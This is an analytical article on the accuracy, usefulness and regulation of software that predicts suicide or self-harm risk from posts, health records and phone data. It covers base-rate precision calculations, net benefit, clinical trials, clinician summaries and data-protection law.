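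Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, compares leaving children unmonitored online to sending them to a playground without fences or supervision. His comparison assumes that monitoring makes students safer, but the investigation found no independent research showing that it measurably reduces student suicide.

Storing the alerts also puts students' privacy at risk, even when Gaggle has interpreted their writing correctly. In response to a records request, the Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. Newsday reported that anyone with the link could read the files without a password. The district apologised.

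### Alerts to parents in 2026

Instagram now sends some alerts based on what teens search for, without interpreting their posts. In February 2026, Meta announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that Instagram would alert parents who used its supervision tools if their child repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm within a short time. The alerts began in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada, and reached supervising parents worldwide in August.

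A search is even more ambiguous than a post. Searching for the word "suicide" counts towards an alert, so a teenager who is worried about a friend or researching a school essay could set one off. Instagram already blocks such searches and shows the teenager sources of help instead. Meta alerts a parent only after a few searches, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. It also warns that too many would make the alerts less useful, which is the problem Radar's subscribers faced.

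In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags the conversations, and a person reads each one before Meta contacts a parent. This review can remove obvious jokes, but Meta still alerts the parent when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services about users of any age who seem to be at imminent risk. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, found that Meta AI had missed clear signs of self-harm and suicide risk.

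Supporters and critics disagree about both the alerts and Meta's motives. Larry Magid, head of the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, said that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be at risk. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told the Associated Press that Meta had acted because it was on trial in two states over harm to children, Newsday reported.

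Meta told parents and teenagers about the search alerts before they began, whereas Samaritans notified none of the people Radar monitored. The notice may lead some teenagers to search elsewhere. Whether an alert helps the others depends heavily on the parent who receives it. Many parents will respond with concern, and Meta sends them advice on how to start the conversation. But if a teenager's distress comes from violence or rejection at home, a correct alert could go to the parent causing it.

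## Calculating what an alert is worth: base rates, false alarms and net benefit

Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on their error rates, on how common true cases are among the people monitored, and on what happens to someone after an alert. Even if Meta and the school monitoring companies published their error rates, readers would still need the other two to judge the alerts. SAIPH, the model that scores tweets for signs such as stress and hopelessness, is a good worked example because Roy and colleagues reported both its recall (0.80) and its specificity (0.789).

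### From one in four to one in 27

With those error rates, SAIPH flagged about 222 of the 277 people in its test sample who had tweeted about their own suicidal thoughts, and 625 of the 2,961 who had not. So about 26% of the people it flagged were true cases.

True cases made up 8.6% of that sample. Among all of a platform's users, the share would probably be much lower. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 users are having suicidal thoughts and that SAIPH is as accurate as it was in the test:

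| | True cases | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 20,889 | 21,689 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 78,111 | 78,311 |

Precision is now 800 out of 21,689, or 3.7%, which is one in 27. If $p$ is the base rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times p}{\text{recall} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

SAIPH wrongly flags 21.1% of non-cases in both calculations. The test sample had about 11 non-cases for every true case, but the 100,000 users include 99 for every true case, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Specificity would have to be about 99.2% for half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, with recall still at 80%.

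The 1% base rate is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the platform and the period. EARLY-SIB, for example, had a precision of about 10% on the Dutch children's forum, at a base rate of nearly 4%.

### Rarer outcomes

A platform or clinic may care more about suicide attempts than about suicidal thoughts. If one user in 1,000 attempted suicide in the period the software covers, the same recall and specificity would give 80 correct flags and 21,079 false ones. Precision would be 0.38%, or about one correct flag in 260. The real figure would probably be lower, because attempts are likely to be harder to predict than tweets about suicidal thoughts.

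The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, makes such calculations quicker. For SAIPH it is 0.80 / 0.211, or about 3.8. Multiplying the odds that someone is a true case before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. At a base rate of 1% the odds before a flag are 1 to 99, and 3.8 times that is 0.038, which is equivalent to the precision of 3.7%.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates precision for a range of likelihood ratios, using one-year rates of six outcomes from earlier research. It treats a likelihood ratio of 10 as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test. The SAIPH column below uses the same calculation, though nobody has tested SAIPH on these outcomes.

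| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision with SAIPH's ratio (3.8) | Precision with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 7.2% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 21% | 41% |
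| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 42% | 66% |

Alerts from a mediocre test used on recent patients can therefore be correct more often than alerts from a much better test used on the public. But a forecast for a whole year is of little use to someone deciding what to do this week, and base rates over shorter periods are lower. Only 2.1% of people harm themselves in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital, so even a test with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a precision of about 30%.

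### Net benefit

Whether a precision of 3.7% is acceptable depends on the response, and net benefit is a measure that takes the response into account. It requires choosing a threshold $t$, the lowest risk at which one would be willing to act. Someone who would act at a risk of 2% accepts 49 false alarms for each true case, while someone who would act only at 5% accepts 19. For $N$ people, with $TP$ correct flags and $FP$ false ones,

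$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For SAIPH and the 100,000 users, a threshold of 2% gives

$$0.008 - 0.20889 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} = 0.0037$$

which is as good as finding 374 true cases with no false alarms at all. At 5% the same calculation gives -0.0030, so it would be better to switch the software off. The sign changes at 3.7%, because net benefit is positive exactly when precision is higher than the threshold.

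Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. Giving everyone the response without software counts as flagging every true case correctly and everyone else falsely. The next table compares this option with SAIPH. The pairing of responses with thresholds is only illustrative, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

| Threshold $t$ | Possible response | Net benefit, SAIPH | Net benefit, everyone |
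|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Showing a helpline number | 0.0076 | 0.0080 |
| 0.5% | An automatic message offering help | 0.0070 | 0.0050 |
| 2% | A private message from a trained volunteer | 0.0037 | -0.0102 |
| 5% | An alert to a parent or school | -0.0030 | -0.0421 |
| 20% | A police visit | -0.0442 | -0.2375 |

SAIPH has a higher net benefit than responding to everyone or to no one only at thresholds between about 0.26% and 3.7%. If a response is almost harmless and costs almost nothing, showing it to everyone makes more sense than deciding who needs it. If the response is intrusive, software this inaccurate should not trigger it directly.

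Suppose human reviewers read all 21,689 flagged accounts and forward 80% of the true cases and 10% of the others. That leaves 640 true cases and 2,089 false alarms, which raises precision to 23% and makes net benefit at the 20% threshold slightly positive, at 0.0012. But at two minutes per account, the reading would take more than 700 hours, and the system would miss 360 true cases instead of 200. The assumed reviewer accuracy is also generous, since reviewers would see the same ambiguous tweets as the software.

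Net benefit counts every correct flag as a gain, which is justified only if the response to the flag helps. Only studies of that response, such as trials, can show whether it does.

### When a score of 0.90 means 8%

Acting at a threshold of 5% requires knowing which users have a risk of at least 5%, so the model's probabilities need to be calibrated. Of the people to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% chance, about 10% turn out to be true cases. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it would be the same if every probability were ten times too high.

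Many classifiers in this field learn from collections in which half of the posts are suicidal. Such a model learns that half of all posts are suicidal, so its probabilities will be far too high on a platform where 1% are. If the share of true cases was $s$ in the training data and is $p$ in use, the correction is

$$\text{real odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{s/(1-s)}$$

With $s = 50\%$ and $p = 1\%$, this divides the model's odds by 99. A score of 0.50 corresponds to a real risk of 1%, a score of 0.90 to about 8%, and a score of 0.99 to 50%. Someone who wanted to act at a risk of 5% should flag scores above 0.84. If they treated the scores as risks and flagged everything above 0.05, they would include people with a risk as low as about one in 2,000.

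The correction works only if training and use involve the same kinds of suicidal and other posts, in different proportions. That is unlikely for a classifier trained to separate r/SuicideWatch from r/teenagers, because most posts elsewhere look like neither. It is safer to check the probabilities on a sample of posts from the place where the software will run.

A model can also be overconfident because it fits its training data too closely. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 602 patients aged 15 to 24 with depression in Guangzhou, China, 30 of whom (5%) attempted suicide within 30 days. The model used clinical interviews and questionnaires. In the training data, 43% of the 10% of patients with the highest scores attempted suicide. Among the 181 patients held back for testing, 20% of those above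 the same cut-off did, compared with 3.6% of the rest.

These percentages correspond to 3 attempts among 15 flagged patients and 6 among the other 166, so the model missed two-thirds of the attempts. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.7 percentage points, but the largest was 21.6. Sun and colleagues call the model well calibrated because a statistical test found no significant mismatch, but with so few attempts the test could easily have missed a real mismatch. They describe the model as a proof of concept that is not ready for clinics.

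### Predictions from medical records

Health services have much more information about their patients than platforms have about their users, and researchers have tested predictions based on health service data on a far larger scale. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine learning that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records and 249,000 events. The studies mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registries, and none used social media. The reviewers excluded studies of suicidal thoughts and self-reported attempts.

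| Outcome and study design | Estimates | AUC | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

A cohort study follows a group of people and counts who harms themselves, while a case-control study compares people who did with people who did not. Recall was much higher in the case-control studies, partly because the two groups often differ more than real patients do. Precision for self-harm looks similar in both designs because Spittal and colleagues calculated it with the same base rate of 2.1%. The case-control studies themselves often had nearly as many cases as controls, and their precision was sometimes above 80%. Most tests of social media classifiers also use a case-control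 design, so their precision needs to be recalculated with a realistic base rate too.

In the cohort studies, more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide had been classified as low risk. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen for risk or decide who gets treatment, and no better than older risk scales. The comparison with those scales relies on earlier reviews, so it is weaker evidence than a test of both on the same patients. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, but better studies would probably find that the algorithms perform worse.

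The pooled recall also depends on the threshold the reviewers chose. When a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of patients, which keeps specificity high but makes it hard to find most cases. A lower threshold would find more people and raise more false alarms. The reviewers calculated that precision would be high enough to be useful only with a likelihood ratio of at least 20 and a base rate of at least 16%, or a ratio of at least 50 and a base rate of at least 6.5%. The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9.

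Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, argue that low precision is avoidable. They used hospital, insurance and death records from Maryland to distinguish people who had died by suicide from people who were still alive. A simple regression model that flagged the 10% of hospital patients it ranked at highest risk, roughly 95,000 people, found 77% of the suicides with a precision of 1.6%. A model tuned for precision and recall that flagged only the top 0.1% found 47% of the suicides with a precision of 96%.

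The 96% is too far above the other results for a better threshold alone to explain it. The model may partly have learned how the records of people who have died differ from those of the living. When it had to separate suicides from other deaths, its best precision and recall were much lower (20% and 48% with the top 10% flagged), although suicides were about 20 times as common in that comparison. The researchers say that the model still needs testing on new data and in randomised trials. Even if the 96% held up, the model would miss more than half of the suicides, which is Spittal and colleagues' objection.

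### When an inaccurate test can be worth the money

Poor predictions can still save money or lives. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation study that estimated how accurate a test must be for a suicide-prevention programme to be cost-effective. At 95% specificity, the test needed a recall of at least 17% for a programme of active contact and follow-up, and at least 36% for cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. The algorithms in the review exceed both thresholds, with a recall of 45% or more at a similar specificity.

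In the simulation, treating the flagged people can be worth the cost even if most of them would never have attempted suicide. But a test with a recall of 36% misses nearly two-thirds of the people who will attempt suicide, many of whom could have benefited from the same treatment. Spittal and colleagues would rather offer every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare. This is a strong argument in a hospital, where staff already know who the patients are. It is harder to apply to a platform with hundreds of millions of users, which can show everyone a helpline number but can't offer everyone an assessment.

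SAIPH's specificity is lower than the simulation assumed, so the simulation's results don't apply to it directly, but the likelihood ratios can be compared. The minimum ratio in the simulation is 3.4 for contact and follow-up (17 / 5) and 7.2 for therapy (36 / 5), and SAIPH's ratio is 3.8. With the same base rate and costs, SAIPH might therefore justify contact and follow-up but not therapy. It would also flag about a fifth of all users, so a programme that was good value per person could still be unaffordable.

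### Who gets the false alarms

An average net benefit can hide groups for whom the alerts do more harm than good. Suppose that SAIPH found 80% of true cases in one group of users and 60% in another, with the same base rate of 1% and the same false-alarm rate. At a threshold of 3%, its net benefit would be 0.0015 for the first group and -0.0005 for the second. This risk is worth taking seriously because the models that predicted depression severity well for White Facebook users hardly worked at all for Black users.

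Kitchen and colleagues checked their models for bias using the equal odds difference, which is 0 when a model makes errors at the same rates in two groups. For their most precise model, the difference was within 0.03 by sex and 0.09 by race, but reached 0.20 by age. Across all their models, it was as large as 0.56 between patients with and without a psychiatric condition. The models generally did better for people with a psychiatric diagnosis, outpatient care or a recorded social need. The researchers suggest that people with little access to care have too little in their records for a model to use, much like people who rarely post on social media.

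The same study shows how much the choice of model depends on how serious each kind of error is. The researchers scored the models with F-beta, a version of F1 that can weight recall and precision differently. When they gave recall ten times the weight of precision, the best cut-off for the more precise models moved from the top 0.1% of patients to the top 1%. A weight of ten is easy to calculate with, but it is less informative than a net-benefit threshold because it isn't tied to a particular response to an alert.

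### Asking people every day

Another approach is to repeatedly ask people at high risk how they feel. FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) describes a study of more than 600 people, led by the psychologist Matthew Nock. The adults had received emergency psychiatric treatment, and those aged 12 to 19 had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. After they left hospital, an app offered them six optional surveys a day for three months, then one a day for the next three. Each survey had 20 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10, three about suicidal urges and intent and 17 about moods.

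Nearly 500 people completed at least one full survey, and together they answered more than 77,000. Using the answers and details such as how long people took to open a survey, the team forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. Agitation was a much stronger sign than depression. Each extra point of agitation raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%, so someone at 10 would be nearly three times as likely to attempt suicide as someone at 0.

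This recall is far above the 45% to 46% in Spittal and colleagues' cohort studies, and a week is a much more useful period than a year. But FAS Current gives no false-alarm rate, so the figure doesn't show how many people the forecasts would flag for every attempt they caught. A rough calculation can show what is at stake. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report*, 12.9% of emergency psychiatric patients attempted suicide within a month, or about 3% a week if the attempts were evenly spread. With a recall of 75% and that base rate, precision would be:

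- 10% if specificity were 80%;
- 32% if it were 95%;
- 70% if it were 99%.

All three would be much better than SAIPH's 3.7%, mainly because the participants were already at high risk. But a weekly forecast has more chances to give a false alarm. At a specificity of 95%, someone who made no attempt in six months would get 1.3 false alarms on average.

The team also forecast 87% of "suicide-related events", which include attempts and hospital stays to prevent them. This figure is harder to interpret because a system alerted staff when someone in the study reported high intent. If some of those alerts led to a hospital stay, the same answers would have produced both the forecast and the event. An alert that prevented an attempt would instead have made a correct forecast look like a false alarm.

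Surveys need people who are willing to answer several times a day. Data that phones collect passively would avoid this problem. Barrigon and colleagues (2023) used phones to build daily activity profiles, and changes in those profiles predicted suicide attempts and emergency psychiatric visits within a week with an AUC of 0.78, though only 18 participants attempted suicide.

Typed text is the passive data closest to social media posts. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* analysed more than six million entries, including messages and web searches, from 465 adolescents at raised risk. A word list designed for young people detected suicide-related entries better than large language models given a few examples. But when people read such entries, they judged that only 14.5% expressed the writer's own current suicidal thoughts and 20.2%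 were jokes or exaggeration. If every suicide-related entry triggered an alert for current suicidal thoughts, about six in seven alerts would be wrong, even in this high-risk group.

Timing an alert is difficult too. *In their own words* examined the typing of five adolescents who were hospitalised in a suicidal crisis during a six-month study. Suicide-related language and negative mood increased in the ten days before hospitalisation for four of them, but the same signals appeared at other times. With an average of 21,000 entries per person, even a 1% false-alarm rate per entry would produce about 210 false alerts per adolescent.

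## Clinical trials, clinicians' judgements and legal conditions

Only a trial can show whether alerts help the people they concern, and medical researchers usually carry out several cheaper checks first.

### From accuracy to usefulness

1. External validation: researchers test the finished model on people or data from a source it was not built on.
2. A silent run: the software scores real people as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened, and learn how many alerts to expect.
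3. A trial: staff act on the software's output for some people and not for others, ideally chosen at random.
4. Monitoring: after release, somebody keeps checking errors and outcomes, because slang, users and clinicians' habits all change.

A silent run is harder to justify ethically with posts than with medical records. A clinic patient whose score nobody sees will still meet a clinician, who may notice that something is wrong. If software flags a stranger's post and the researchers have agreed to do nothing, the person who wrote it may get no help. A platform could reduce this problem by running the software while its moderators respond to posts as usual.

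No software that reads social media posts seems to have completed all four steps. SAIPH has had a partial external validation on Canadians who shared their tweets, though the group that built the model also ran the test. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Social web mining for suicide prevention* lists a much smaller check, in which psychiatrists compared an algorithm's results with their own interviews with nine hospital patients. There seem to be no published silent runs. Meta and the school monitoring companies went ahead with live use but have published no outcomes.

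### A randomised trial on a peer-support app

Only one completed randomised trial seems to have acted on a classifier's reading of posts. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, ran it on Koko, an anonymous app where people described stressful situations and other users helped them see those situations differently. A neural network marked each post as "crisis" or "not crisis", where a crisis meant a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm from the person's own actions or someone else's abuse. When the network was less than 95% confident that a post showed a crisis, three trained moderators decided. Against trained coders' labels on more than 10,000 posts, recall was 64% and precision 90%.

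During six weeks in 2017, 29,304 people posted and the system flagged 1,580 of them. Koko then asked those people whether it was right. About two-thirds said they were in a crisis, most often because of suicidal thoughts. Another 281 said the system had misclassified them, and 264, or one in six of those flagged, said they had been writing about someone else. The system's precision was therefore about 66% by the posters' own accounts, compared with 90% when other people judged the posts by reading them.

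The true figure may lie between the two, because some people may have denied a crisis for fear of a visit from the police. In a follow-up survey, 41% of those who had reported a false alarm said they had used a crisis service, as did 48% of those who had written about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the denials were untrue. However, someone worried about a friend also has good reason to contact a crisis service.

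The trial randomised what people saw after they were flagged. Koko showed all of them a list of crisis services and asked half how likely they were to use it. Only 22% of those asked said "very likely". The others in this half could pick a reason for their reluctance and read a short reply. For example, people who feared the police learned that fewer than 1% of calls to helplines lead to an emergency visit.

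Hours later, 48.9% of this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who did not answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The researchers did not measure whether anyone felt better or went on to harm themselves. Morris co-founded Koko.

The trial also can't show whether the classifier was useful, because the classifier flagged people in both groups. The researchers tested a message, which might have helped people the classifier missed. To test the classifier, they would have needed a group whose posts nobody scored.

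Harvard researchers, including Nock, planned a similar trial on RallyPoint, a social network for American servicemembers and veterans. *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* describes a classifier they had trained on 8,449 labelled posts from a military social network. They hoped to enrol 1,000 users with flagged posts, according to *Using social media to help reduce suicide risk among servicemembers and veterans*, a page for potential volunteers. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* lists the trial as terminated with 29 participants.

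The trial ran from November 2023 to March 2025, according to Syfrah (2023), a website that republishes registry entries. It therefore enrolled fewer than two people a month. The entry gives no reason for stopping. One sister trial, *Intervention 1*, on encouraging other users to reply, also ended early. The researchers withdrew the other, *Intervention 2*, on stigma.

*Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025) reviewed randomised trials published up to May 2025 and found six. In three of them, researchers used data from psychotherapy trials to predict how patients would fare, but did not randomise patients to have the predictions used, so the count could make the body of evidence look larger than it is. The review also reports a total of 793 participants and fewer than 300 in every trial, although the Koko trial alone analysed 652. It rated the evidence as low certainty.

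### Alerts in a neurology clinic

The closest evidence from ordinary medical care comes from software that used health records instead of posts. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts in three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The model behind the alerts had already been validated and tested in a silent run. It estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details.

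Over six months, the estimate reached the 2% threshold at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). The researchers randomly assigned each of these visits to an interruptive or a passive alert. The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen. The passive alert was a note in the patient's summary panel that opened the same window only if the clinician moved the cursor over it.

| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert |
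|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the first result, clinicians decided to assess about 11 times as often, which is a very large effect. Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but 18 is the odds ratio. The effect on documented assessments was smaller, because only about half of the decisions to assess after an interruptive alert led to a documented assessment.

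A year earlier, without alerts, clinicians had documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits. The interruptive alert seems to have nearly tripled that rate, though other things may have changed during the year. The passive alert did no better than no alert. Even an accurate score on a dashboard can have no effect if busy staff don't look at it.

The trial could not show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric hospital stays or mental health emergency visits within 30 days. The model's average risk estimate was 3.4% for one group and 3.3% for the other, so if its probabilities were right, about 19 of the 561 patients would be expected to have attempted suicide. Some may have done so and gone to another hospital or told nobody, but the model probably also overestimated the risk in neurology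 patients. The alerts probably don't explain the lack of recorded attempts, because clinicians rarely responded to the passive ones.

A trial that could detect a difference in attempts would have to be far larger. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

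If alerts cut suicide attempts from 3% to 2%, a trial would need about 3,800 patients per group to detect the difference. If attempts were as rare as the Vanderbilt records suggest, it would need many times more. Nobody has run such a trial for software that reads posts, and RallyPoint's 29 participants show how hard recruitment can be.

### When finding people does not help them

Even perfect identification of people at risk may not reduce harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (JAMA, 2022) reports a trial in outpatients who had disclosed frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire, so no software had to infer what they were thinking. The researchers offered one group care management and another online training in skills for coping with strong emotions, while a third group continued with usual care.

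Self-harm was no less common among patients offered care management or skills training. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT)* reports fatal or non-fatal self-harm in 3.1% of patients in usual care, 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered skills training. The increase with skills training was statistically significant.

People who declined the offers had the lowest risk, and those who started but dropped out within three months had the highest. These differences may reflect who chose to take part, so they don't show that dropping out raises risk.

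This result weakens the economic case for using inaccurate predictions, which holds only if contact and follow-up work. Other forms of support may well do better than the two in this trial, and the Koko message led more people to say they had used a service. A company that plans to offer help to flagged users would still need to test whether its own offer helps.

### Summarising a patient's posts for a clinician

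In a more modest use, a patient already in care chooses to share their posts, and the clinician reads a language model's summary of them before an appointment. Nobody has to decide from a single post whether to send the police. The clinician can ask the patient what an ambiguous line meant and correct the model's mistakes.

In *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, Klein, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of such summaries using 30 timelines from TalkLife, a peer-support platform. The timelines came from a collection averaging 35 posts per timeline. Three graduate students in clinical psychology wrote summaries covering the person's mental state, their patterns of relating to themselves and others, and changes over time.

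The software was Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, in its 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers could run it on their own computers, which kept the posts private. The simplest approach was to ask Llama for a summary in a single step. The other two approaches had three steps:

1. Llama highlighted phrases of possible clinical importance.
2. Llama, or in the other version a neural network called TH-VAE, condensed the timeline into a short first-person account.
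3. Llama turned that account into a clinical summary.

The students then read each timeline and rated four summaries of it from 1 to 5, without knowing which were written by software. A fellow student had written one of the four.

| Average rating | Students | Three steps, with TH-VAE | Three steps, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| General usefulness | 3.63 | 3.28 | 3.38 |

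The paper's abstract describes the TH-VAE version as better than the Llama-only version on both measures, but it scored lower on usefulness, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The gaps in usefulness between the students and the two three-step versions were also not statistically significant, but with 30 timelines that is weak evidence that the summaries were equally useful. On patterns of relating and changes over time, the three-step summaries scored about as well as the students'. The single-step summaries were clearly less useful.

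Two clinicians who had not taken part in the earlier work compared the summaries of four timelines in more detail. The models' summaries covered more and sometimes included things that the students had left out, such as an aggressive way of communicating. But they were worse at picking out what mattered, and sometimes suggested diagnoses that the posts didn't support.

One student explained how a person wanted closeness, expected to be hurt because of an earlier experience, became angry, and then turned to self-harm and despair. The model described the same relationship only in general terms. The models' summaries also varied much less from person to person than the students' did. Summaries that could describe almost anyone are of little use to a clinician who already knows the patient.

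The comparison probably favoured the students. They had trained together and written the competing summaries, so they may have shared ideas about what a good summary contained and recognised each other's style. Llama 2 is also much weaker than 2026 models, which would probably make fewer factual errors.

The raters could check the summaries only against the posts, so better writing would not show whether a summary is true of the person. No one used the summaries to treat a patient. TalkLife's users, mostly teenage girls struggling with self-harm, had agreed to research through the platform's terms of service, which is much weaker consent than choosing to show posts to one's own therapist.

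### What clinicians and patients think of it

Many clinicians already read what patients write, without software to analyse it. In a survey described in *Incorporating Information From Electronic and Social Media Into Psychiatric and Psychotherapeutic Patient Care*, 71 of 115 outpatient clinicians (62%) had viewed at least one patient's electronic or social media as part of care. Most of this was email and text messages, so the survey is limited evidence about public posts. Half of the clinicians invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

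In *Designing a Clinician-Facing Tool for Using Insights From Patients' Social Media Activity* (Yoo, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2020), 92% of the clinicians who had looked at patients' social media thought that it made treatment more effective. This was their own impression, as the survey did not follow the patients. Only 3% said that any patient had raised privacy concerns. Yoo and colleagues point out that patients may trust their therapists or may find it hard to refuse them.

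Yoo worked with clinicians to design a tool that would show them information from patients' posts. A later study, *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights From Patients' Social Media Activities* (Yoo, Ernala and colleagues, 2021), evaluated a prototype. Such a tool could give clinician and patient something specific to discuss in a session.

*Testing a Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity* summarises reservations found in other studies. Therapists doubted whether posts reflected a patient's mood accurately. Patients did not want their posts to become the sole focus of therapy, and adults were less willing to share private messages or their location than simpler data, such as when their phone screen was on. In a study of adolescents at risk of suicide whose therapists monitored their social media, some of the adolescents said they might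 become less likely to seek support from peers online.

Research has begun to move beyond opinions. *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care* is a randomised trial in patients with mood or anxiety disorders. One group received usual care, and the other received usual care from clinicians who also had a dashboard of the patient's activity on social media and in electronic messages. This design suits testing whether the dashboard is clinically useful, but it doesn't test whether software can tell a joke from a disclosure.

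### Clinical guidelines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, published its current self-harm guideline in 2022. The guideline tells staff not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, and not to use them to decide who receives treatment or who goes home. Staff should also not sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Instead, they should find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

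A classifier that labelled a patient "severe risk" would do what the NICE guideline tells staff to avoid, although NICE was not writing about social media. A summary that helped a clinician ask better questions would fit the guideline more easily, as long as nobody turned the summary into a score.

Hertel, Strahm and colleagues (2026) think prediction still has a place. In *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning*, they accept that guidelines have moved from predicting risk to managing it, but argue that sorting patients already at high risk could help clinicians tailor treatment.

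Hertel and colleagues studied 255 adolescents at a German clinic, 38% of whom attempted suicide within two years. Their best model used clinical interviews and questionnaires rather than social media posts, and had a precision of 67% and a recall of 56%. The precision was high largely because attempts were so common in this group. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all existing programmes for adolescents who have already attempted suicide have failed to show a significant effect, which limits what better sorting of patients by risk could achieve.

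The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) has an AI taskforce whose plans include position statements and guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies, according to IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*. In June 2026, IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* set out priorities from discussions at the World Health Assembly in Geneva. These included a properly funded handoff to a trained person instead of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines, rules for the design of whole systems, and a role for young people in decisions about them. The priorities include no accuracy standard for software that reads posts.

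### Device rules and data protection

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, such software is a medical device if its maker says it is meant to diagnose, predict or monitor disease, among other purposes. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body normally has to assess it before release, and the requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could cause death. The maker must provide clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after release, but the regulation doesn't require a randomised trial in every case.

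In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on it. A summary that linked each statement to the patient's posts might meet that condition, but a bare score from a neural network probably would not. Software that alerts parents or moderators is not exempt, because they are not health professionals.

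A platform that presents its system as a safety feature may avoid medical device rules, even if its alerts lead to people being hospitalised. Such a system could affect someone more than many regulated devices do, with less evidence to support it.

Data-protection law applies whatever the maker calls the software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK has largely kept, bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that ordinary data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive fact. A suicide-risk score is therefore likely to be health data even if the software calculated it from posts that don't mention health.

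Explicit consent is one exception, and it suits a patient who shares posts with a clinician, although the posts may include messages from friends who have not consented. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but someone who posts in public has hardly made public an inference about their mental health that they may not know exists. A third allows processing to protect a person's life, but only if that person is unable to consent, so it is a poor basis for scanning millions of people who could be asked for consent.

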